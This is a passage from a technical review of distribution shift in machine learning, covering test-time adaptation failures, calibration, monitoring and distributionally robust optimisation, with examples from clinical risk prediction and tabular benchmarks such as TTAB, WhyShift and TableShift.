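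Patients may also be harmed before an update is ready. A hospital that admits 20 patients a day needs three weeks to admit enough patients for the 420 outcomes in the earlier calculation, plus the time each outcome takes to appear. Epic's sepsis alerts surged over only about six weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Adaptation can respond to such a change within one batch of patients, and a robust model may already allow for it, although either method can rely on wrong assumptions about what has changed.

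A more fundamental problem is that acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and doctors treat them early because of it. Treatment prevents half of the 40 expected cases, so the hospital's records show a risk of 20%. The recorded inputs and outcomes would be the same if a new protocol had required early treatment for these patients whatever the model predicted. In that case, the hospital could safely lower the prediction to 20%. But if there is no such protocol, doctors may see the lower prediction and stop treating early, and the risk would return to 40%. To tell the two situations apart, the hospital also needs to know why doctors treated each patient.

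*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated this effect with a published health-record model. It assumed that doctors treated some of the patients the model flagged, and that treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes. The measured AUROC fell as doctors treated more of these patients and as the treatment became more effective, although the model's ability to predict untreated risk had not changed. A hospital might respond by replacing a model that still worked. In a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity when it was retrained, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

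Good measured accuracy can be misleading too. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die, and the predictions will appear correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while harming patients, and that a fall in its AUROC can be a sign that it is helping them.

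This complicates updates to models already in wide use. Scotland's health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission, and they may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of the score, which its developers prepared while doctors were using the third. If a doctor's help keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, the new version may learn that similar patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

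## Can unlabelled data steer adaptation safely?

Test-time adaptation cannot measure a model's errors on new data, so it optimises something it can measure, usually by lowering the entropy of the predictions or matching the new feature statistics to the old ones. This works as long as these changes also reduce errors. On corrupted photographs they often do, at least for a while. But entropy can fall while errors rise, and users may not notice if they have no outcomes to check the predictions against.

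### How adaptation makes a model worse

Matching the feature statistics can remove the information that separates the classes. Suppose a feature is −1 in one class and +1 in the other, and the classes were equally common in training. The feature's training mean was then 0 and its standard deviation 1, and the model's decision boundary is at 0. If a new batch contains only the second class, its mean is +1, and normalisation moves every value to 0, on the boundary. Real values would scatter around +1, so normalisation would make the batch's statistics match the training statistics but put about half the values on the wrong side of the boundary.

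Minimising entropy can cause collapse, where the model predicts the same class for every input. Suppose adaptation can change only an offset b, which the model adds to the log-odds of every input. Of 100 inputs, 60 have log-odds of +1 (a 73% probability of class A) and 40 have log-odds of −1 (27%). The model classifies all of them correctly. At first, each input pulls b towards its predicted class with equal strength, so the 60 outweigh the 40 and b rises. This brings the 40 closer to an even split, which weakens their pull. Once b passes 1, the model assigns all 100 inputs to class A, and every further step makes it more certain. By the time b reaches 3, the average entropy has fallen from 0.58 to 0.20, but the error rate has risen from 0% to 40%.

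Confident mistakes reinforce themselves in a similar way. If fog makes a model mistake some cats for dogs, lowering the entropy strengthens the features that led to those predictions, and the model may then misclassify more cats. The next update starts from the altered model, so errors can build up over a long stream.

In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) ran Tent, which minimises entropy by adjusting a network's normalisation, through the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C one after another. The average error was 56.9% when they restored the original model at the start of each corruption and 70.9% when they let the changes carry over. Both versions had an error of 70.8% on the first corruption, but on the last, heavy JPEG compression, the error was 47.6% with resets and 74.9% without. Even without resets, Tent was better on average than no adaptation, which gives an error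 of about 82% with this kind of network.

### The TTAB benchmark

By 2023 researchers had published many adaptation methods but tested them with different networks, settings and shifts. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten of them in a common benchmark, TTAB: recomputed normalisation statistics, Tent, SHOT, test-time training, T3A, MEMO, NOTE, CoTTA, SAR and conjugate pseudo-labels, which are related to Tent and derive their objective from the training loss. The benchmark also included EATA's penalty against forgetting, as an addition to other methods.

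The researchers used two protocols. In the episodic protocol, the method starts from the original model for every batch and takes up to 50 steps (25 on large datasets), and the researchers keep the version that classifies the batch best. In the online protocol, the method carries its changes forward from batch to batch, and the researchers also search for the best learning rate and number of steps. They use the true labels to make these choices in both protocols, so the results estimate the best each method could do rather than the performance a user should expect.

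The table gives error rates for the online versions. PACS tests models on an unfamiliar visual style, such as sketches. The label-shift test uses ordinary CIFAR-10 images, ordered so that a few classes dominate each part of the stream. The last row gives results for corrupted images ordered in a similar way.

| Test | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent | SHOT | NOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
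| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3% | 27.5% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4% | 72.3% | 61.9% | 62.4% | 69.8% |
| PACS | 39.5% | 27.6% | 22.7% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 14.8% | 12.7% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 29.1% | 38.1% | 24.2% | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, strong label shift | 7.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 39.1% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, classes arriving in runs | 44.3% | 79.9% | 79.6% | 51.2% | 25.7% |

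Tent halved the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 but raised it about tenfold under strong label shift. The images in the label-shift test were undamaged, and the original model already classified 92% of them correctly. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone did as much harm as Tent, which suggests the cause is the normalisation failure in the −1 and +1 example. The harm was smaller when the class mix was less extreme. In the mildest of three versions, Tent's error was 16.2%, compared with 6.5% without adaptation.

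NOTE, which adapts to a memory balanced across the predicted classes, avoided most of the damage. SAR did not, and its error was 75.8% under strong label shift, even though it was designed for difficult data streams. Its developers recommend using it with networks that normalise each input separately, but this comparison used batch normalisation.

MEMO's error under strong label shift was only 0.1%, but this figure is probably misleading. MEMO adapts to each image separately, so the order of the images should hardly matter. Yet its episodic error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 38.1% to 12.7% when the classes arrived in runs. Using true labels to choose the most accurate version may explain this drop. If nearly every image in a batch shows a ship, this method favours a version that calls everything a ship.

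Adaptation also did little about misleading features. On Waterbirds, only T3A and test-time training consistently reduced the worst-group error, to 22.3% and 24.0% at best. Tent's improvement depended on an unrealistic choice of settings. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO had reached 8.6%, but with a different network and with group labels in training. On Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its class, the best method had an error of 67.1%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

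The results also depended heavily on the settings. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, Tent's accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7% across 25 combinations of learning rate and number of steps. SHOT's ranged from 9.7% to 74.1%. At one learning rate, taking five steps per batch instead of one cut Tent's accuracy from 73.3% to 33.7%.

Tuning was difficult even with the true labels. Zhao and colleagues used them to select the version of the model that had classified the latest batch best, then continued adapting from that version. Accuracy rose for the first several batches and then dropped quickly. A version that suits one batch particularly well can be a bad starting point for the next.

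Models that handled corrupted images better before adaptation generally also performed better after it, and SHOT sometimes made weak models worse. Adaptation helped less when models had been trained with AugMix or PixMix, which expose them to heavily altered images, but these models still had the lowest final errors.

In another test, the researchers gave a model good features but trained its final classifier on a skewed mix of classes. When the corrupted test images had the same mix, SHOT reduced the error from 12.6% to 5.4%. When they had a different skewed mix, SHOT reduced it only from 96.5% to 95.0%, because correcting the features did little to offset the classifier's bias towards the classes that were common in its training data.

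### Choosing settings without labels

In ordinary training, developers compare settings on labelled validation data. The best settings for adaptation depend on the target data, including how severe the shift is, how long it lasts and the order of the inputs. Testing the settings properly therefore requires target labels, which developers lack.

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, asked how well developers could choose a method's settings without target labels. They ran seven methods on five datasets and, for each method with settings to tune, compared several ways of choosing among 8 to 16 configurations. They tried picking the configuration with the lowest entropy, the one whose predictions changed least when the images were slightly altered, the one most accurate on labelled source data, and the one that had worked best on another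 dataset. For comparison, they also chose using 100 random target labels and using all the target labels.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted model scored 18.0%. AdaContrast uses pseudo-labels and also trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image.

| How the settings were chosen | Tent | EATA | MEMO | AdaContrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
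| Lowest entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 22.6% | 33.3% |
| Most consistent predictions | 29.8% | 23.4% | 24.4% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on source data | 28.0% | 28.9% | 24.2% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy on another dataset | 31.1% | 14.6% | 23.9% | 31.8% |
| 100 target labels | 30.3% | 32.3% | 23.6% | 31.8% |
| All target labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% |

Choosing settings by lowest entropy failed badly for the methods that minimise entropy, because a collapsed model also has very low entropy. On CIFAR-100-C, it left Tent with 5.3% accuracy, compared with 53.6% without adaptation and 60.2% when the researchers chose settings using all the labels. Choosing by consistency failed similarly for AdaContrast, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. A criterion worked better when it differed from what the method was already optimising, but no criterion that avoided target labels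 reliably came close to the best settings.

When settings were chosen using all the labels, EATA ranked second overall and Tent sixth, but Tent ranked above EATA under four of the five label-free criteria. EATA has more settings, so it gains more from perfect tuning and has more ways to go wrong without it. MEMO was the only method robust to every way of choosing settings, because it restores the original model after each image, but it was about ten times slower than the others.

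Settings that worked on a short stream could also fail on a longer one. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-100-C test images ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with settings chosen on another dataset and 60.4% with the best settings. A hospital that tested its settings for a week would not know whether they would still work after a year.

Sometimes it is better not to adapt the model, because no setting of the adaptation method improves it. On DomainNet-126, which covers photographs and other styles of image, the unadapted model scored 54.7%. Even with the best settings, Tent scored 52.2% and EATA 54.4%.

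With 100 target labels, accuracy was usually within one percentage point of the best, although EATA on ImageNet-C fell almost four points short. That is a small number of labels for a dataset of photographs, but it may not be enough for a rare clinical outcome, since 100 patients at the hypothetical sepsis hospital would include only about 12 cases. A hospital with these labels can also use them to recalibrate the model directly.

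### Confident predictions and correct risks

In risk prediction, the outcome is often uncertain even when the inputs are known. A clear photograph of a cat should get a confident prediction, so high entropy usually indicates a problem with the model. But a patient's record may contain everything the hospital knows and still leave a 5% risk of sepsis. A prediction of 5% is then correct, and reducing its entropy makes it wrong.

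Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 5% risk of sepsis, and the model predicts this correctly. Minimising entropy pushes any prediction below 50% towards 0. If these predictions fall to 1%, the average entropy drops from 0.199 to 0.056 and the method appears to have succeeded. But about 50 patients will still develop sepsis, while the model now predicts 10. Its expected log loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, rises from 0.199 to 0.240.

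Higher-risk patients are affected too, because even a correct prediction of 40% is below 50% and so moves towards 0. If adaptation lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.5, a patient with a 15% risk gets a prediction of 9.7% and falls below a treatment threshold of 10%. The AUROC would not reveal the problem, because the ranking of patients stays the same.

Research on image classifiers confirms that adaptation makes models overconfident. Studies usually measure this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Tent on CIFAR-10 images with a single kind of noise. The calibration error rose steadily and had tripled by the end of the stream, although the shift never changed.

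Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, found the same trade-off in vision-language models. They tested CLIP on ten datasets of specialised categories, such as aircraft types and flowers. The most accurate method, ECALP, which spreads labels through a network of similar images and text prompts, raised average accuracy from 55.8% to 59.4% but also raised the calibration error from 5.7% to 32.2%. C-TPT, a version of test-time prompt tuning designed to limit overconfidence, raised accuracy less, to 57.4%, but kept the calibration error to 6.6%.

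Nam and colleagues instead correct the confidence after adaptation, with a method called SICL. It makes 20 variants of each image by adding noise to the means and standard deviations of the network's early features, which mostly reflect visual style. The share of variants that get the same prediction as the original becomes the initial confidence. The method then reduces this confidence if the prediction also survives changes to the image's content, since a prediction that ignores content is suspect:

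$$\text{confidence} = (\text{agreement across styles}) \times (1 - \text{agreement across altered contents})$$

Across three datasets, three types of network and five adaptation methods, SICL had an average calibration error 13 points lower than the alternatives and was the best in 63 of 72 comparisons. When the corruption kept changing on ImageNet-C, its average calibration error was 8.4%, compared with 10.9% for the next-best method. SICL changes only the stated confidence, so it does not make the predictions more accurate.

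SICL is a poor fit for clinical risk. The average and spread of a set of laboratory values may show how ill the patients are, so they should not be treated as style. The confidence formula also fails for rare outcomes. If a patient has a 5% risk of sepsis, the prediction "no sepsis" may stay the same under every change to both style and content. The formula then gives the prediction a confidence of 0, although it has a 95% chance of being right.

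### Monitoring an adapted model

Another response is to accept that adaptation may fail and try to detect when it does. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, do this with confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one planned check, and repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. A confidence sequence is wide enough to hold at every point in the stream at once, so the hospital could check after each batch.

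Their alarm sounds when a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original model's error on source data by more than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance was five percentage points in most of their experiments on classification error. They set the bounds so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

The method cannot observe errors directly, so it flags predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Some flagged predictions will be correct, and 1,000 labelled source examples show how often this happens. The bound on classification error is then

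$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{share flagged in use} \;-\; \text{share flagged but correct on source data}$$

For example, if 8% of source inputs were flagged but correct, and the model flags 40% of the new inputs, at least 32% of the new predictions should be wrong. The monitor then allows for sampling error. Because adaptation changes how confident the model is, the method runs each updated model on the same 1,000 source examples and resets the threshold. A collapsed model also makes many errors on those examples, which helps the monitor detect that the model's confidence has become unreliable.

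In the experiments, the monitor raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet images or on satellite images where the model's error rose but stayed within the tolerance. On severely corrupted images, it raised the alarm within 25 batches for every adaptation method tested. It also detected the collapse that the researchers induced in Tent by setting a very high learning rate. Uncertainty worked poorly for methods such as T3A that adapt only the final classifier, but distance to the nearest class template worked better.

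The bound assumes that, in the new data, the share of flagged predictions that are correct exceeds its source value only if there are enough unflagged errors to make up the difference. The assumption held in nearly all the experiments, but nobody can check it in deployment without labels. If patients' risks change while their inputs do not, the model's uncertainty stays the same and the monitor does not detect the change.

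Averaging over the whole deployment also delays detection of late failures. Suppose the error rate is 20% for 900 batches, the same as on the source data, and then jumps to 60%. The average takes another 129 batches to pass 25%, even if every label is available. The method also requires labelled source data, which a vendor may not share with a hospital.

### Asking for a few labels, or starting again

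Active test-time adaptation requests labels for selected inputs while the model is in use. Earlier methods requested at least one label from every batch. Huzaifa and colleagues also select which batches to label, requesting a label when predictions are more confident than in recent batches, within an overall budget. They request the label for the input on which the current model disagrees most with a slowly changing average of its past versions. The model then learns from both that label and the entropy of its predictions.

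Labelling one image in every 320, with labels in only a fifth of the batches, reduced a vision transformer's error on a set of sketches from 66.8% to 59.1%. On ImageNet-C, labels helped more when the model ran for a long time without resets. With one label per batch of 64 and no resets, the error was 53.3%, compared with 56.9% for the best method without labels, a version of EATA that omits its penalty against forgetting. When the models were reset at each new corruption, the errors were 51.6% with labels and 52.0% without. Most of the labels' benefit therefore came from limiting the accumulation of errors.

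These experiments supplied each label immediately. When labels arrived late, active methods performed much worse, because the model had changed in the meantime. Such delays are a serious obstacle in medicine, where an outcome may take days or months. Recalibration also has to wait for outcomes, but the model it corrects stays fixed while they accumulate.

Resetting needs no labels, but the system must decide when to reset. The researchers knew when each corruption began, whereas a deployed system would have to infer it. Resetting too often discards what the model has learned. In the TTAB results for CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error was 26.9% when it was reset for each batch and 21.7% when it kept adapting across batches.

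A reset also cannot prevent a failure that happens within one batch. Under strong label shift, Tent's error in TTAB was 76.8% with a reset for every batch, practically the same as without resets. Resetting did not help because the model still recomputed the batch mean from the same skewed inputs.

### What later benchmarks found

Newer methods have improved on Tent on the image corruptions that researchers use most. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports an average ImageNet-C accuracy of 18.2% for the unadapted model, 42.9% for Tent and 49.1% for CMF, a method from 2024. In the earlier TTAB benchmark, NOTE avoided most of the damage from a skewed stream, though it still did slightly worse than the unadapted model on uncorrupted images.

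Progress is less clear for vision-language models. Sheng and colleagues compared 15 methods under the same conditions, using the original test-time prompt tuning from 2022 as a baseline. With a CLIP model based on ResNet-50, the baseline's accuracy on the specialised datasets was 57.8%, and none of the newer methods that adapt to one image at a time beat it. Methods that learn from earlier images did better, and ECALP had the highest accuracy, 59.4%. In a separate comparison on five ImageNet datasets, the best method scored 48.1%, the 2022 baseline 47.2% and unadapted CLIP 44.2%.

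The benefit of adaptation also still depends on the original model, as TTAB found. SigLIP, a later vision-language model, scored 73.9% on the specialised datasets without adaptation. The 2022 baseline raised this to 74.1%, while the other six single-image methods lowered it. Adaptation helped more on the ImageNet datasets, where one method raised SigLIP's average from 69.0% to 73.5%. Of eight single-image methods applied to a version of CLIP already fine-tuned with labelled images, four reduced its accuracy on the specialised datasets.

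Real data streams may contain inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, such as cases of a disease absent from its training data. Entropy minimisation can make the model confident that such an input belongs to one of its classes. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested SAR and three methods designed for this problem. They mixed corrupted CIFAR-10 images with images of house numbers and unfamiliar objects, and corrupted ImageNet images with images of textures and new but related objects. The methods had trouble classifying the known classes accurately while rejecting the unknown ones, and they used some unknown inputs to update the model.

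Deliberately altered images can also do harm. When Sheng and colleagues mixed them into the stream, five of eight methods that learn from earlier images lost more than a point of accuracy on the unaltered images. The methods may have stored the altered images as examples of the wrong class.

Adaptation also takes time, which most evaluations ignore. Sreeram and colleagues timed nine methods on a graphics processor. Recomputing the normalisation statistics added about 3% to the processing time, but Tent took 2.4 times as long as the unadapted model and SAR 4.9 times. They also compared the methods in 240 timed tests, which paired each of 15 corruptions with 16 combinations of deadlines, delay penalties and limits on total computing time. With unlimited time, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions, but it won only 29 of the timed tests.

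In the strictest deadline test, new batches arrived as fast as the unadapted model could process them. Tent processed only 41% of the batches and classified 40.3% of the images in them correctly, which was 16.6% of all the images. The unadapted model classified 18.2% of all the images correctly, and recomputing statistics raised this to 30.8%. With four times as long between batches, the methods ranked almost the same as with unlimited time. Allowing that much time in a video surveillance system would mean that one processor could serve 13 cameras instead of 53. Rankings also changed under time pressure on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, though different methods did best. A hospital that updates its sepsis scores every 15 minutes has far more time for adaptation than a car or a camera.

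Stopping adaptation early can be worse than never starting. In another test, the researchers allowed each method one second of extra computing time and then froze the model. Tent had adapted to about 2% of the batches by then. Its accuracy on the rest was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and four of the other five methods that update the network by gradient steps did equally badly. The failing models' stored normalisation statistics came from too few batches to be reliable. The exception, a version of SHOT, kept the original training statistics, and its accuracy stayed at 32.2%. A hospital that switches off a failing adaptation method therefore needs to restore the original model, including its normalisation statistics.

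## Do real shifts match those that robust training prepares for?

A DRO model cannot collapse the way an adapted model can, but it helps only if its ambiguity set contains the deployment distribution, or comes close to it, and is not so wide that the model becomes too cautious. Whether common ambiguity sets meet these conditions depends on how real data change. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, the usual form of records in applied prediction, where each row might be a patient or a customer and each column is a recorded variable.

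People can usually label a photograph from the image alone, so the correct label rarely depends on where the photograph was taken, whereas a row in a table leaves out much of what determines the outcome. Suppose smokers have a 30% risk of a disease and non-smokers 10%, but the records do not mention smoking. If half the patients with a given record smoke, their average risk is 20%. At another hospital, where a tenth of the patients with that record smoke, it is 12%. Smoking is equally harmful at both hospitals, but the same record carries a different risk at each, so a model that uses only the records faces concept shift.

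### Dividing a loss of accuracy by type of shift

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to measure how much of a model's extra error comes from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. Comparing P(Y|X) between two datasets is possible only for inputs that occur in both. They therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the source and the target:

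$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Here p and q are the densities of the inputs in the source P and the target Q. Let L<sub>P</sub>(x) be the model's expected loss on input x if outcomes follow the source relationship, and L<sub>Q</sub>(x) its expected loss if they follow the target's. The total change in loss then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[L_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[L_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]}_{\text{concept shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]}_{\text{covariate shift}}$$

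In a hypothetical example, a model moves from a hospital with mostly younger patients to one with mostly older patients.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source patients | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target patients | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate at the source | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate at the target | 15% | 30% |

The overall error rate rises from 12% to 27%. The shared distribution is half younger and half older patients. Its error rate is 15% using the source error rates for each age group and 22.5% using the target rates. Concept shift therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 15 percentage points. Covariate shift accounts for the other 7.5, with 3 points from the change between the source and shared distributions (12% to 15%) and 4.5 from the change between the shared and target distributions (22.5% to 27%).

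Real records have too many variables to tabulate like this, so the method trains a classifier to tell source records from target records. If the two datasets are the same size, each source record's weight is proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the target. In the example, younger source patients get a weight of 0.2 and older ones 0.8, which balances the age groups.

The three parts suggest different remedies. In a study of employment predictions, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost accuracy on the general population mainly through the last part, because its training data contained no older people. Labelling some older people's records would address this. When the training data included some older people, but too few, much of the loss was in the first part, which developers can reduce by reweighting the data they have. A model trained in West Virginia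 without a variable for education was affected by concept shift in Maryland, and neither labelling more records nor reweighting would supply the missing variable.

The decomposition needs labelled target data, so it can explain a loss only after it has happened. It also counts part of any label shift as concept shift.

### How common concept shift is

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this decomposition to WhyShift, a testbed built from US census records and traffic data. The census tasks predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The traffic tasks predict whether an accident is severe and whether a taxi ride lasts at least 30 minutes. The reference model was XGBoost, a gradient-boosted model that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct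 the errors of the earlier ones.

The last column below shows how well a model's source accuracy predicted its target accuracy, across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. An R² of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line when target accuracy is plotted against source accuracy.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
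| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift because they found no natural one made up almost entirely of covariate shift. Across 169 source–target pairs, they attributed about 80% of the losses above eight points mainly to concept shift. In a more detailed count in the conference version, concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of cases and over 60% of the loss in 70% of cases, so the split was fairly even in about a sixth of them.

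An expanded version from August 2025, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, covers 8 datasets, 172 distribution pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Concept shift was again the most common type. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result for 7,650 pairs, which cover every combination of source and target state in the three census tasks.

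Nearly all of these are moves from one place to another. The table's one natural shift over time was mostly covariate shift, and a hospital that trains a model on its own records may be closer to that case. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes a newer benchmark, TabReD, whose creators argue that all tabular data change over time and that developers should test on later records.

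Liu and colleagues also suggest why earlier research paid little attention to concept shift. Popular tabular benchmarks trained models on one demographic group and tested them on another, for example white men and then non-white women. These models made only slightly more errors than the best model trained on the target group, so P(Y|X) had probably changed little.

### TableShift

Results from TableShift, another 2023 benchmark, point to different causes but are similar for the methods. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, education, finance and public policy. It included only tasks on which well-tuned standard models had a statistically significant shift gap. The gaps ranged from −1.3 points, for predicting income in an unfamiliar region, to −34.5 points, for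 predicting whether pupils at unfamiliar schools would answer their next question correctly.

The methods included three kinds of gradient-boosted trees, several neural networks designed for tabular data, and DRO with chi-squared, CVaR and group ambiguity sets. They also included six domain generalisation methods, which train on several environments and aim to work in an unseen one. These six and group DRO need at least two source environments, so they could run on only 10 of the tasks. Each method had 100 tuning trials, and the researchers chose its settings by accuracy on held-out source data. No method had access to target data, labelled or unlabelled.

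No method consistently beat the gradient-boosted trees on target data. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but mainly because their source accuracy was lower. For example, a model that scores 80% on source data and 76% on target data has a smaller gap than one that scores 85% and 78%, but it is less accurate on both.

In TableShift, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and models. Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving a model's accuracy on source data is likely to improve its accuracy on target data too. WhyShift's results appear to contradict this because the two papers' figures measure different things. TableShift's correlation pools 15 tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in both settings, which produces a correlation even if source accuracy is a poor guide to which model will do best on a given target.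 WhyShift's R² values compare models within a single shift, which makes them more relevant to a developer choosing a model, and they are low where concept shift dominates.

The benchmarks also seem to point to different causes for the losses. In TableShift, the shift gap correlated with the change in the outcome rate, at about 0.7, but had no clear relationship with the measures of covariate or concept shift. The difference is partly one of definition, because WhyShift's decomposition has no separate category for label shift. The choice of shifts also matters, because pupils at different schools or borrowers in different credit-risk bands may have very different outcome rates.

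If label shift causes much of the loss, methods designed for it should help. TableShift tested two such methods, one of them group DRO with the outcome classes as groups, but they often lowered accuracy on both source and target data. Both methods prepare a model for a range of outcome rates, whereas the prevalence corrections described earlier estimate the new rate. TableShift did not test those corrections because they need target inputs.

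All of TableShift's DRO models were neural networks, so when one performed worse than XGBoost, a tree-based model, either the objective or the architecture could have been responsible. The 2023 version of WhyShift had the same limitation. In preliminary tests, Gardner and colleagues combined group DRO with newer networks designed for tables, but this did not change the overall results.

### Why the ambiguity set mattered less than the model

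The August 2025 version of WhyShift reports that robust methods did no better overall than ordinary training. Within DRO, performance depended more on the type of model, such as LightGBM (a kind of gradient-boosted trees), and how its settings were chosen than on the ambiguity set or its radius.

Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, presents an analysis of about 10,000 DRO models. It relates their target performance to model type (trees, linear models or neural networks), the distance and radius that define the ambiguity set, the kind of shift, and how settings were chosen, controlling for differences between tasks and states. Model type mattered most, and trees performed clearly better than the other types. The effect of the ambiguity set varied between outcomes. DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to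 what it is meant to improve.

Tree-based models did well mainly because they started out more accurate. In the 2023 experiments they were competitive on the target data in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods. DRO was competitive in three settings, two dominated by concept shift and one by covariate shift, and did worse in the other four.

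A real shift can also lie within the ambiguity set and still differ greatly from the shift that DRO trains for. In the hypothetical sepsis hospital, a protocol halves the risk of patients with high lactate. The model predicts the original risks correctly, and developers consider a chi-squared adversary with a radius of 0.25. Log loss is highest for patients who develop sepsis after a prediction of 5%, so the adversary gives them the most extra weight.

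| | Risk with high lactate | Risk for other patients | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| Adversary's worst case | 46% | 17% | 25% |
| After the protocol | 20% | 5% | 8% |

The data after the protocol begins are at a chi-squared distance of only 0.03 from the source data, so the ambiguity set easily includes this shift. But training against the worst case in that set raises the predictions in both groups, and the robust model is less accurate than the ordinary one after the protocol begins. Its guarantee still holds because its loss stays below the worst-case loss. If sepsis had become more common instead, the same robust model might have helped.

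Namkoong found a similar mismatch in the census data. The worst-case distribution for a DRO model trained on California data did not match the real target states. In another experiment, Namkoong trained XGBoost and LightGBM on a worst-case distribution from DRO, which removes the disadvantage of using a neural network. For predicting public insurance, this improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states but lowered overall accuracy considerably.

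The method of choosing settings mattered because the best robust model for the target could not be identified from source data. For income predictions in Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues chose settings on Californian data by average accuracy, by the smallest difference between subgroups, and by accuracy in the worst subgroup, with similar results. Choosing by accuracy on labelled Puerto Rican data substantially improved both DRO and tree models. TableShift tuned on source data alone and may therefore have understated what DRO can do, although a developer with no target labels would also have to tune on source data.

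### Ambiguity sets based on knowledge of the shift

Defenders of DRO can reply that these experiments mostly tested generic ambiguity sets. Namkoong, who has helped develop DRO methods, similarly argues that researchers have chosen sets for mathematical convenience when they should model the shifts that occur. In this view, DRO is useful when developers can describe the likely shift simply, such as a change in the mix of demographic groups.

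Robust training can let the adversary change only certain variables. If a hospital knows that it will replace its lactate analyser, it can protect the model against errors in lactate without losing accuracy by also protecting it against changes in age, blood pressure and every other variable. Some versions of DRO restrict the adversary to changes in the inputs, and others to changes in the outcome given the inputs.

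Namkoong tested limited uncertainty sets on the census data. An income model was trained on people under 25 and used on older people, and the adversary could change only the variables that differed most between the age groups. The public insurance model was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, where the relationship between income and insurance had changed most. Its set allowed for shifts in a few chosen variables and the outcome. In both cases, performance varied greatly with the choice of variables.

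Developers need outcomes from Louisiana to discover that income relates differently to insurance there, and with those outcomes they could also recalibrate or refit the model. A set based on knowledge is therefore most useful when the knowledge comes from other sources, such as a planned change of equipment or experience at similar hospitals.

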